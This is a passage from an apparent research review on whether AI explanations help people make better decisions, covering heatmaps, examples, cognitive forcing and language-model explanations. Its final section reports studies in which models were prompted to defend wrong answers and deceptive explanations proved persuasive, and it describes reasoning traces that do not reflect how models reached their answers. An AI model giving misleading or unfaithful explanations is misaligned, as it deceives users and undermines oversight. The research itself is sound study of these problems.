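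The adaptive explanations were meant to make people sceptical when the AI was likely to be wrong. In each review task, people saw explanations for both sides on the 25 reviews where the AI was least confident, which included seven of its eight mistakes. People agreed with the AI less often on these reviews, as intended. But the AI was right on the other 18, so doubting it across the whole group led people to miss some correct answers as well as avoid some errors. Final accuracy did not improve significantly.

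Participants' comments suggest another reason why the explanations helped so little. Of the comments the researchers analysed, 29 mentioned using the explanation to read faster and only 17 mentioned using it to check the AI's reasoning.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed the two review tasks, in which the explanations added little to what people already knew. The experiment therefore shows that these explanations did not help people who could do the task about as well as the AI. It does not show whether explanations would help on tasks where people have more to learn from them.

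### Does feedback make explanations useful?

Bansal and colleagues told participants the right answer after each case, which few experiments do. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) found such feedback in only 10 of the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected. They argue that people cannot learn when an AI is reliable if they never find out when it was wrong.

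Berger and colleagues' reanalysis gives some support to the idea. With explanations but no feedback, people working with an AI scored 0.31 standard deviations below the better of the person or the AI alone. With both explanations and feedback, they scored 0.30 above it, although the uncertainty interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. When the AI gave no explanations, there was no evidence that feedback made a difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations are useful only when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

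The positive figure may simply reflect how Bansal and colleagues chose their cases, rather than any effect of feedback on explanations. Their experiment supplied 36 of the 65 results from papers that combined feedback with explanations. They deliberately matched the AI's accuracy to people's, which gives a person and an AI together a good chance of outperforming either alone, and people did just as well without explanations. An experiment that gave feedback to a random half of its participants could settle the matter, but none of the 74 papers contains one.

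### Heatmaps in a factory and on X-rays

The clearest positive result comes from people doing tasks from their own jobs. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 48 workers at a Siemens factory to inspect 200 images of circuit boards for defects, such as a missing component. They also asked 113 American radiologists to look for lung lesions (areas of abnormal tissue) in 50 chest X-rays. In both experiments, everyone saw a score from 0 to 100 for how likely the image was to be free of problems. A random half also saw a heatmap highlighting the suspicious parts of the image.

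Only 14% of the images contained a defect or lesion, so someone who called every image normal would have been right on 86% of them. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of problem images that a person correctly identifies and the share of normal images that they correctly call normal.

| | Circuit boards | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy of the AI alone | 95.6% | 82.2% |
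| Balanced accuracy of people with the score | 88.6% | 79.1% |
| Balanced accuracy of people with the score and heatmap | 96.3% | 83.8% |
| Right predictions accepted, without and with the heatmap | 93.5%, 98.6% | 72.4%, 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions accepted, without and with the heatmap | 13.6%, 3.1% | 42.3%, 49.2% |

The gains of 7.7 and 4.7 points are very large for this field. They amount to about 1.0 and 0.5 standard deviations, by a rough calculation from the published standard errors, compared with Haag's average of 0.09. People with heatmaps did not take longer to decide.

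The last two rows of the table show that heatmaps had different effects in the two settings. Factory workers with heatmaps accepted more of the AI's right predictions and fewer of its wrong ones, as an explanation is meant to help people do. Radiologists with heatmaps accepted more of both, and the gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong predictions hardly changed, from 30 points to 33. As in the beer reviews, the explanations mainly made the radiologists agree with the AI more often.

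Agreeing with the AI more often helped the radiologists because it was usually right. The published rates imply that it judged 45 of the 50 X-rays correctly, missing two lesions and raising three false alarms. Radiologists caught 90.4% of the lesions with or without heatmaps, so their whole gain came from reducing false alarms on the 43 normal images from about 14 to about 10.

The choice of measure also affects how the radiologists compare with the AI. With heatmaps, their balanced accuracy was slightly higher than the AI's, but they judged about 79% of the images correctly, compared with the AI's 90%. Balanced accuracy gives the seven images with lesions as much weight as the 43 without, and the AI missed two of the seven.

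The factory result also warrants caution. The AI was wrong on only five of the 200 circuit boards, so the finding that heatmaps helped workers catch its mistakes rests on five images. Senoner and colleagues also had no group that worked without the AI, so their study doesn't show how well the workers would have done alone.

### Why the factory workers gained so much

The experiments by Senoner and colleagues and by Bansal and colleagues differ in several ways, and no single experiment shows which difference caused their results to differ. Some possible causes fit the evidence better than others, though.

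Factory experience can account for only a small part of the gain from heatmaps. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit-board task with online workers, heatmaps still raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points. They nonetheless stress expertise as the difference between their study and earlier experiments, many of which used online workers on simplified tasks.

The AI's advantage over its users seems to matter more. The table below compares these results with those of two earlier experiments, by Lai and Tan and by Buçinca and colleagues.

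| Task | People alone | AI alone | Form of explanation | Gain over unexplained advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews (80 people per group) | 51% | 87% | Highlighted words | +10 points |
| Fake hotel reviews (80 people per group) | 51% | 87% | Similar examples | +8 points |
| Fat in food (19 people with unexplained advice) | 46% | 75% | Examples or ingredient lists | +6 points |
| Beer reviews (about 100 people per group) | 82% | 84% | Highlighted words | −1 point |
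| Circuit boards (48 people in total) | not measured | 96% (balanced) | Heatmap | +8 points |
| Chest X-rays (113 people in total) | not measured | 82% (balanced) | Heatmap | +5 points |

Explanations came with higher accuracy on hotel reviews and food, where the AI was far better than people, but not on beer reviews, where it was barely better. The AI also did far better than factory workers who saw only the score, as it had against people on hotel reviews and food. We would expect this pattern if explanations mainly made people agree with the AI more often, but it rests on a handful of experiments that differ in many other ways.

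Workers with heatmaps also rejected more of the wrong predictions, so agreement with the AI alone cannot explain the factory result. The heatmap probably helped by making the AI's prediction easy to check. A circuit board has many small parts, and workers spent about five seconds on each image. Workers could tell from a low score that something might be wrong, but not where. The heatmap marked the place, so a worker could compare that component with the same one in a picture of a faultless board, which all workers had. This is similar to checking the drawn path in Fok and Weld's maze.

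A highlighted patch on an X-ray is harder to check. It shows the radiologist where to look, but the radiologist has no image of the same patient in good health for comparison and must still do the difficult part of the job, which is deciding whether a faint shadow is a lesion. A highlighted word in a review helps even less, because the reader already knows where the words are and has to weigh them against the rest of the text. All three explanations are feature attributions, but they leave people with very different amounts of work. Nobody has yet tested this account directly, for instance by removing the picture of the faultless board.

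Other experiments suggest that the factory result is unusual. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies of heatmaps on images, found that heatmaps can improve performance but often make no difference or even do harm. Benefits were less common when people had to judge the image than when they had to judge the AI. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues on diagnosing hospital patients, which Senoner and colleagues cite, explanations added only 1.5 points. The participants also saw deliberately biased models, which may have made them trust the AI less.

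*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed 16 set-ups with explained advice, covering 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people. In this data, expert dermatologists also did no better with explained advice than with unexplained advice. The paper proposes collecting the judgements of people and the AI independently and combining them afterwards, so that nobody has to decide how far to trust an explanation. This method raised the dermatologists' accuracy by 3 points and beat explained advice in 11 of the 16 comparisons. It did worse on hotel reviews, where people's own judgements were little better than guesses and so added almost nothing.

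### Feature attribution against examples

Most experiments test only feature attribution, usually as highlighted words or a chart of weights. Fewer compare it with examples, and their results conflict.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found in favour of examples. They asked 26 people either to judge from a personal profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or to guess someone's profession from a short biography. Each person judged 16 cases alone, then later judged them again with the AI's predictions. For eight of the cases, the AI showed how much each feature had counted towards its prediction. For the other eight, it showed the two most similar people in its training data, with its prediction and the true answer for each. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got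 wrong, six of the 16.

With feature attribution, people decided no better than they had alone and followed the AI's wrong predictions too often. With examples, they followed fewer wrong predictions and achieved complementary performance, meaning that people and the AI together did better than either did alone.

Participants talked through their decisions, which gave the researchers some idea of the reasons for the results. People overruled the AI when they had a strong sense of the right answer, when the explanation relied on features they thought irrelevant, or when they saw signs that the AI could not handle the case. One participant ignored a prediction about a truck driver's income because it contradicted what they knew about trucking. Highlighted words tended to interfere with these judgements. One person complained that the highlights led them to "think less", and another scanned the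 coloured words instead of reading the biography. The examples appeared separately, so people could form their own view before looking at them.

The experiment does not show that examples are better in general. Everyone who saw a prediction also saw an explanation, so we can't tell whether the examples improved on plain advice or only avoided the harm done by feature attribution. Each person saw just three wrong predictions with each form, or 78 decisions per form in total. Even if those decisions were independent, a difference would have to be at least about 16 percentage points to stand out clearly from chance. The participants were also unusual, since nearly three-quarters had often used machine-learning tools or considered themselves experts.

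The two forms also differed in content, because only the examples included true answers, as in the hotel experiment. Someone who copied the true answer of the most similar person would have been right on about 60% of cases, close to the AI's 62.5% on the cases that participants saw. The examples therefore worked as a rough second opinion, which can expose an error even if it does not explain how the AI reached its prediction.

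In a larger experiment, with 274 people, no form of explanation improved any kind of reliance over plain advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) compared feature attribution, examples, both together and advice without explanation, and measured reliance by comparing people's answers before and after the advice. People accepted wrong advice more often when the explanation included examples, even though these explanations seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to understand. Combining examples with feature attribution did not bring out the strengths of each.

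Thinking aloud may partly explain the conflict. Casolin and colleagues had wondered whether people would study examples closely enough to benefit from them without being asked to describe their reasoning. Their own results are consistent with that doubt, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

Other comparisons add to the disagreement. Casolin and colleagues describe a clinical experiment by Du and colleagues in which people accepted about as much advice with either of the two forms. In an image task by Humer and colleagues, examples helped people recognise wrong advice, but feature attribution had no significant effect. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) contrasts Chen, Liao and colleagues' result on incomes with an experiment by Wang and Yin on predicting reoffending. In Wang and Yin's experiment,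 showing how much each feature contributed met more of the researchers' goals than the other forms did, if people knew something about the subject.

Some of the conflict comes from the word "example", which covers several things. An AI can show typical members of a category, the cases most similar to the one in question, or the most similar cases that had the opposite outcome. It can show the true answers for these cases or only its own predictions. These give people different evidence about whether the AI is right, so there is little reason to expect the same effect from each.

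Examples can also mislead. In a bird-identification experiment by Morrison and colleagues, which Casolin and colleagues also describe, examples that disagreed with the AI's suggestion were especially deceptive. Participants may have used the accuracy of the examples to decide whether to trust the AI, instead of using the examples to check its answer. If so, inaccurate examples could make them distrust good advice.

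### Can the experiments pick a winner?

Haag's meta-analysis also compares forms, each measured against unexplained advice:

| Form of explanation | Average gain (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Feature attribution is the only form with a significant gain, but the three forms did not differ significantly in Haag's test, so it may not be the best. The interval for examples is more than twice as wide as the one for feature attribution and contains all of it, so examples could be clearly better, clearly worse or the same.

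A single experiment is unlikely to settle the question. With 100 people in each of two groups, an experiment will usually detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, which is over four times Haag's average effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.09, it would need about 1,900 people in each group. If the true gap between feature attribution and examples were the 0.04 in the table, it would need nearly 10,000 in each. None of the experiments described here is close to these sizes. These figures assume that each person sees only one form of explanation. Designs in which everyone sees both need fewer people.

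Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they find, because only a large difference will reach significance. In the X-ray experiment, the gain had to be about 3.5 points to be significant by the usual two-sided test. An experiment of that size would usually miss a true gain of one point, and whenever it detected the gain, the estimate would be several times too large.

The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that all forms work equally well. It is stronger evidence against any form having a large advantage across tasks, because the pooled intervals largely exclude gains of more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. Individual tasks can produce much larger effects, as the circuit-board task did.

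Haag interprets the results using cognitive fit theory, which holds that people do better when the form of information suits the thinking a task requires. A heatmap suits a search for a small defect. A counterfactual might suit someone who wants to know what to change in a loan application, but it helps less when someone has two seconds to classify a comment as abusive. If this is right, researchers will learn more by varying the task and the form together than by looking for the best form overall. However, the theory is a useful guide only if it predicts in advance which form suits which task, and most of the experiments in Haag's analysis were not designed to test such a prediction.

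## Does it help to make people think before they accept advice?

An explanation can't improve a decision if people don't read it, and *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* directly tested how often they do. Participants predicted whether university students would drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion and explanation. In one case, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation that told readers to pick the answer contradicted by both the data and the AI. Only 13% of participants followed it, although all had passed an ordinary attention check.

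The other 87% were not necessarily careless, since the AI had agreed with everyone's first answer on that case, the easiest in the set, and they had little to gain from reading on. Throughout the experiment, people spent about half as long on their final answer when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Those who took less than two seconds were right at least as often as those who took longer.

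Spending more time reading an explanation did not mean that people checked the advice better, either. The researchers presented the same feature weights in the form of highlights, a bar chart or a text. People who got the text took about four times as long over their final answer as people with no explanation, and they switched to the AI's answer more often. But among those with no experience of AI, people who got the text switched in 77% of disagreements where the AI was right and 73% of those where it was wrong.

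### When is checking worth the effort?

People generally prefer to avoid mental effort. Louise David and colleagues analyzed more than 100 studies and found this preference across a wide range of tasks and participants, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, work out when that effort makes it rational to accept advice from an AI that is less accurate than the person. Suppose the AI is right with probability P_AI. Someone who works the case out alone is right with probability P_H, but this costs effort λ. A right answer earns γ and a wrong one costs β. Accepting the AI's answer is then at least as good a choice whenever

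P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

Suppose a right answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and the effort of working it out is worth 2. The last term is then 2/20, or 0.1, so a person who would be right 85% of the time should accept advice that is right 76% of the time. If the stakes were ten times as high, the term would shrink to 0.01, and the same person should work out the answer instead.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) apply similar reasoning to explanations in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes the answer much easier to check. They tested this with mazes in which a simulated AI suggested which of four exits was the real one. The AI was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was the path to the suggested exit, either highlighted on the maze or written as directions ("left,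 up, right"). When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The table below uses invented effort scores to illustrate the account's prediction. Suppose getting the answer right, instead of trusting the AI, is worth 4 points on average. People should then make the effort only if its score is below 4.

| Maze and explanation | Least effort needed | Prediction | What Vasconcelos and colleagues found |
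|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, none | 1 | Solve it | Less overreliance than on medium mazes |
| Easy, highlighted path | 1 | Solve or check it | No clear change |
| Hard, none | 10 | Accept unchecked | High overreliance |
| Hard, written path | 9 | Accept unchecked | No clear change |
| Hard, highlighted path | 3 | Check it | Less overreliance, higher accuracy |

The results for medium mazes fit the predictions less well. Highlighted paths led to less overreliance than written ones, as predicted, but not clearly less than the AI's answer alone.

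A larger bonus also led people to follow fewer wrong suggestions in an experiment where 114 people solved hard mazes for either 1 cent or 50 cents per right answer. In another experiment, people could give up part of their pay to receive explanations. Out of 100 credits, they gave up about 17 more for a highlighted path on a medium maze than on an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one.

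The most effective explanation turned the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong suggestion. This explanation is also the least realistic, because the program drawing the path had to know where the AI had gone wrong. Even the plain highlighted path showed every error to anyone who traced it. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that highlighted words or image patches usually give much less complete information.

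Their account could also explain the disappointing results of Bansal and colleagues. Judging reviews may have been too easy for explanations to save much work, and the arguments about logic questions may have been too hard to follow. This is plausible, but almost any failure can be blamed on a task that was too easy or an explanation that was too hard. To test the account outside mazes, researchers would need to measure how much effort it takes to do the task and to follow the explanation before they know the results.

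### Deciding first, waiting and asking for advice

A designer can also make it harder to accept advice without thinking. In medicine, checklists and compulsory pauses do this, and researchers call them cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three in an AI adviser. Some people had to answer before seeing the advice and could then revise their answer. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, and a third group saw it only if they clicked a button.

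The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. For each suggested replacement, the AI's explanation gave the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour. The simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove in a quarter of the meals. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove. The last row is a rough calculation from the other two.

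| | No AI | Explained advice shown at once | Explained advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals the AI got right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

Making people think first more than tripled the share of right answers on meals where the AI was wrong, though people with no AI still did much better on those meals. It made no significant difference overall. This may be because people who thought harder also seem to have rejected more good advice (last row).

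If those figures are roughly right, forcing improved decisions by 19 points on meals the AI got wrong and worsened them by 5 points on meals it got right. These effects would cancel out if the AI were right about 79% of the time, and forcing would make decisions worse overall if the AI were more accurate than that. This is only an illustration, since the 5-point loss is uncertain and people may behave differently with a better AI.

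Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so the experiment does not show whether deciding first works better than waiting.

Buçinca and colleagues also compared people by need for cognition, a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys demanding mental work. On meals the AI got wrong, 11% of people high in this trait chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement with forcing, compared with 2% without it. Among people low in the trait, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing could therefore widen the gap between the two groups. The evidence for this is weak, however, because forcing improved both groups'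 results by similar amounts, 21 and 17 points, on the simpler step of finding the right ingredient.

### Advice only when it is needed

Showing less advice might save effort as well as reduce overreliance. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked people whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right on 92.5% of pairs.

In one experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer automatically for half the pairs and only on request for the other half. When they had to request it, they did so for 27% of pairs. Overall accuracy was about the same either way. People followed advice more often when they had asked for it, probably because they asked when they were unsure. They also made more mistakes on pairs where the AI was right but they had not asked for its answer.

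In a second experiment, people always saw the AI's answer and could ask for its similarity score for the two faces. They asked on 13% of pairs and, by contrast, followed the AI less often than usual on those pairs. They seem to have asked when they already doubted the advice, and the score did not change their minds.

A third experiment, with 86 people, showed the AI's advice only when it contradicted the person's first answer. People then kept their first answer in 84% of cases where that answer was right and 41% where it was wrong. They were also less confident when accepting right advice than when rejecting wrong advice.

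Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance at the cost of more underreliance. The final answers in the third experiment do not fit that summary well:

| Share of all decisions | Advice shown at once | Advice shown only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer wrong, AI right | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Final answer wrong, AI also wrong | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| Final answer right | 92.3% | 93.2% |

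With delayed advice, people made fewer mistakes when the AI was right and more when it was wrong, the reverse of the expected trade-off. They accepted less of the wrong advice they saw, but this accounted for only 0.9% of decisions. In another 1.9%, they had made the same mistake as the AI, so nothing prompted them to reconsider. The difference in overall accuracy was not significant. The AI was wrong on only nine of the 120 pairs, so the second row depends on very few faces.

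In the student dropout experiment, people who had spent longer on their first answer were less likely to switch when the AI disagreed. This gives some support to Schoeffer and colleagues' concern that people cling to a first answer. Keeping that answer helps if it was right, but spending longer on it doesn't guarantee that it was.

### Evidence without a recommendation

All these designs eventually tell people what the AI would choose. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposes that decision aids instead help people test their own ideas. A doctor who suspects melanoma would ask for the evidence for and against it, then do the same for other possible diagnoses. Miller calls this approach evaluative AI, or hypothesis-driven support. He accepts that recommendations may still work best in some settings, such as decisions made at a large scale.

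One way to present such evidence is to give each feature a weight of evidence, which measures how much more likely that feature is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

weight of evidence = log [ P(feature | hypothesis) / P(feature | not hypothesis) ]

Suppose a third of houses sell for a high price, so the odds of a high price are 1 to 2. Suppose also that 60% of high-priced houses are very well built, compared with 15% of the others. The ratio is 4, and the weight is its base-2 logarithm, so good construction has a weight of +2. If 20% of high-priced houses are old, compared with 40% of the others, the ratio is one half and old age has a weight of −1.

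A well-built old house therefore has a total weight of +1, which doubles the odds of a high price from 1:2 to 1:1 and raises the probability from 33% to 50%. Adding the weights this way assumes that age and construction quality are independent both among high-priced houses and among the others.

The person sees the weight of each piece of evidence and can discount any piece that seems irrelevant. For example, a doctor could ignore evidence that comes from hair on a patient's skin. This would be much harder with only a recommendation.

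*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach in two experiments on house prices. Participants divided 100 points between low, medium and high prices according to how likely each seemed. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw only that evidence. The third, hypothesis-driven group saw the evidence about all three prices but no prediction.

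The hypothesis-driven group made more accurate judgements than both other groups. It relied less on wrong predictions than the group that saw recommendations, but showed slightly more underreliance. Participants' written comments suggest that the hypothesis-driven group also focused more on the evidence and less on background knowledge.

This result is promising, but unlike the recommendation group, the hypothesis-driven group had no recommendation and saw evidence about two more prices. A group with all the evidence and a recommendation would show which difference mattered. The extra evidence alone may not be enough, since Bansal and colleagues found no overall benefit from giving people reasons for a second answer along with a recommendation, though their tasks were different.

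Removing the recommendation does not entirely hide the AI's opinion. If all the hypotheses are equally common, as the three price groups were in the housing data, the AI predicts the one with the highest total weight, so people can work out its prediction by adding up the evidence. The design may help because it makes people look at the alternatives as they do this.

The same approach can use named concepts instead of raw features. In *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues describe a tool that takes a photograph of a skin lesion and shows how concepts such as "irregular streaks" count for or against each of seven diagnoses. They measured how accurately the underlying models classified images but did not test whether the tool improves doctors' decisions.

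### Paying people to think

If people accept advice because thinking takes too much effort, an employer could pay them for the effort. In the formula above, a bonus of λ/P_H for each right answer that someone works out alone would, on average, exactly offset the effort. If the effort is equivalent to losing 2 points (λ = 2) and the person has an 85% chance of being right (P_H = 0.85), the bonus would be about 2.4 points.

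Holstein and colleagues tested such bonuses with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. They could accept the AI's answer for each photograph or classify it themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. The other two groups earned 3 pence for every right answer, plus a bonus if they had classified the photograph themselves. The bonus was 3 pence on any photograph for one of these groups, and 6 pence for the other, but only on photographs where the AI had low confidence.

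| | No bonus | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus when AI confidence was low |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer accepted directly | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Right answers in five minutes (approximate) | 16.3 | 17.0 | 15.4 |

The bonuses greatly reduced direct acceptance, but some of that reduction did not reflect independent work, because many people clicked "solve" and then entered the AI's answer to collect the extra money. The rate of entering the AI's answer after clicking "solve" was 45% with the bonus on every photograph, 32% with the targeted bonus and 17% with no bonus.

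The targeted bonus seems to have directed people's effort to where it was useful. Accuracy rose from about 50% to 57% on photographs where people were expected to outperform the AI, but by only one percentage point (0.09 standard deviations) overall. An overall difference that small between groups of 60 could ordinarily easily be due to chance. The paper reports it as highly significant, apparently because of how the analysis weights participants.

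The last row of the table, calculated from the two above it, shows that people with the targeted bonus produced about one fewer right answer in five minutes than people with no bonus. They were slightly more accurate but slower, and they reported a higher mental workload. Whether the extra thought is worthwhile depends on the job. A clinic may accept fewer cases per hour to avoid one missed tumour, but a service that sorts holiday photographs would not slow down for a small gain in accuracy.

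Making people wait 30 seconds on every case wastes a lot of time if the AI is usually right, so Buçinca and colleagues suggest making people think first only where it is likely to improve the decision. That requires a good estimate of when the AI will be wrong, which is hard to get. In Bansal and colleagues' work on adaptive explanations, most of the AI's least confident answers were still right.

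### What people learn

Effort that doesn't improve a decision now may still build skill for later ones. In *Let people fail!*, Matarese, Rea and colleagues (2024) gave 55 people 30 minutes to learn to run a simulated nuclear power plant, without telling them its rules or its goal. Of these, 22 could ask a computer what it would do and why, 22 could ask a humanoid robot the same, and 11 had no help. Everyone then ran the plant for ten minutes and took a test on how it worked.

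The people who taught themselves learned more about the task than those with an explainable agent, possibly because they had to try actions and work out the consequences, while the others could ask for the next step. But the self-taught group was very small. Also, the group with the computer took part in Germany and the other two in Italy, so differences between the participants could have affected that comparison.

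Half the people with an agent received contrastive explanations, which give the reason the agent would take one action rather than another. Such an explanation could address a person's likely mistake, for example by giving the reason adding water is better now than lowering the fuel rods. Matarese and colleagues adapted their explanations to the person using the agent. These explanations helped people finish faster with the computer, but with the robot they only made people more likely to follow its suggestions. Neither result shows that people would make better decisions without the agent afterward.

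## Do explanations written by language models improve decisions?

Most of the explanations discussed so far were highlights, examples or short prepared arguments. The AI systems most people now use give fluent written explanations, which a language model can write for almost any answer, including a wrong one.

### Where the reasons come from

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates how likely each possible next token is, given the text so far, and picks one. It generates reasons the same way it generates answers, and this process does not guarantee that the stated reasons match the calculation that produced the answer.

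If a model gives its answer first, the reasons that follow are a post-hoc explanation and cannot have caused the answer. The model can often write an equally fluent explanation for the opposite answer. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 complete both "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because" for the same headlines.

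Newer reasoning models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The trace can affect the answer because the model calculates every later token from text that includes it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted hints in the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen models, steering them away from something that over 99% of their answers normally included. With the hints, fewer than 15% of the Qwen models' answers included it. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was about 26% with extreme hints and 44% with plausible ones.

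*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on. If researchers change the trace and the answer stays the same, the trace is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer. Even a trace that influences the answer can omit other influences. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites earlier work in which models did not always follow their own traces and correct traces were only loosely connected with correct answers. It also notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a summary instead of the trace itself, which adds another step between the user and the model's working.

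Readers are poor judges of whether an explanation reflects how a model reached its answer. In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, people said in 56.5% of cases that DeepSeek-R1's own trace helped them understand how it had reached its answer. They said the same in 83% of cases about arguments that a different model had written afterwards.

A faithful trace can still contain bad reasoning. For a single decision, whether readers can check the reasons, as they can with the path in Fok and Weld's maze example, may matter more than whether the trace is faithful.

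### Explanations compared with sources

In fact-checking, people can check an explanation against the documents. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true or false. Other people had used Wikipedia to write the claims and tried to make them as misleading as possible. Each participant judged 20 claims with one of five kinds of help, so each group had only 16 people. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations from ten Wikipedia passages per claim and judged 78% of the claims correctly.

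| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Verdict, explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides, no verdict | 73% | 56% |

People judged 74% of claims correctly with explanations and 73% with passages, compared with 59% with no help. Copying GPT-3.5 every time would have scored 78%. People took about one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half minutes with passages. But when GPT-3.5 was wrong, people with explanations did worse than people with no help, and adding the passages did not significantly improve their accuracy.

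No group saw GPT-3.5's verdict without an explanation, so the experiment does not show how much of the effect came from the explanation. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) included that comparison. The researchers gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. GPT-4o wrote the answers and explanations, and half the answers were wrong because the researchers had asked it to defend the wrong answer. Each person saw answers with and without an explanation, and with and without links to three real web pages.

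| | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy when the AI was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| People's accuracy when the AI was wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |

The explanation made people agree with GPT-4o more often whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone made people more accurate in both cases. Adding an explanation to the sources cancelled most of their benefit when the AI was wrong. (Accuracy on wrong answers is low throughout because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong without help.)

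Most participants (189 of 308) never opened any of the source links. On questions the AI got wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time when they opened a link and 24% of the time when they did not. They chose when to click, so some of that gap may reflect more careful people or easier questions. Links also made answers look more credible to some participants, which would be dangerous if the pages were irrelevant or did not exist.

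Explanations for wrong answers sometimes helped people by accident, because they included facts that contradicted the answer. The explanation for the wrong answer about Brazil gave the correct population figures, about 213 million out of 430 million, which is roughly half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way. People reached the right answer 30% of the time with these three and 17% with the other nine. Three questions are too few to separate the effect of the contradiction from the difficulty of the question. But Si and colleagues also found that when people correctly rejected one of GPT-3.5's explanations, the most common reason they gave was that it contradicted itself.

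Danry and colleagues tested explanations they had selected for quality. The 1,192 participants rated the truth of news headlines or trivia statements on a five-point scale, then could revise their ratings after seeing GPT-3's verdict, either alone or with an explanation. When the verdict on a headline was wrong, adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.32 points more than the verdict alone did, and lowered belief in true ones by 0.72 points more. For false headlines, explanations were 0.35 points less persuasive when their reasons did not support the verdict.

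Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This may be weak evidence that deception is more persuasive, because someone who already leans towards the right answer has less room to move towards it than away from it.

### Arguments for one side or both

A model that can argue for either answer can also show people both arguments. In the fact-checking experiment, showing both raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% when GPT-3.5 was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when GPT-3.5 was right. Participants mostly chose whichever argument seemed stronger, and an invented fact can make the wrong one look strong. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. The argument against it correctly ranked him fifth, while the argument for it repeated that he was third, and a reader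 without the records cannot tell which is right.

Palod and colleagues kept the AI's answer on the screen and added arguments for and against it. Participants, who had finished high school, judged whether DeepSeek-R1 had correctly solved problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each group had 25 people, and each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
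|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |

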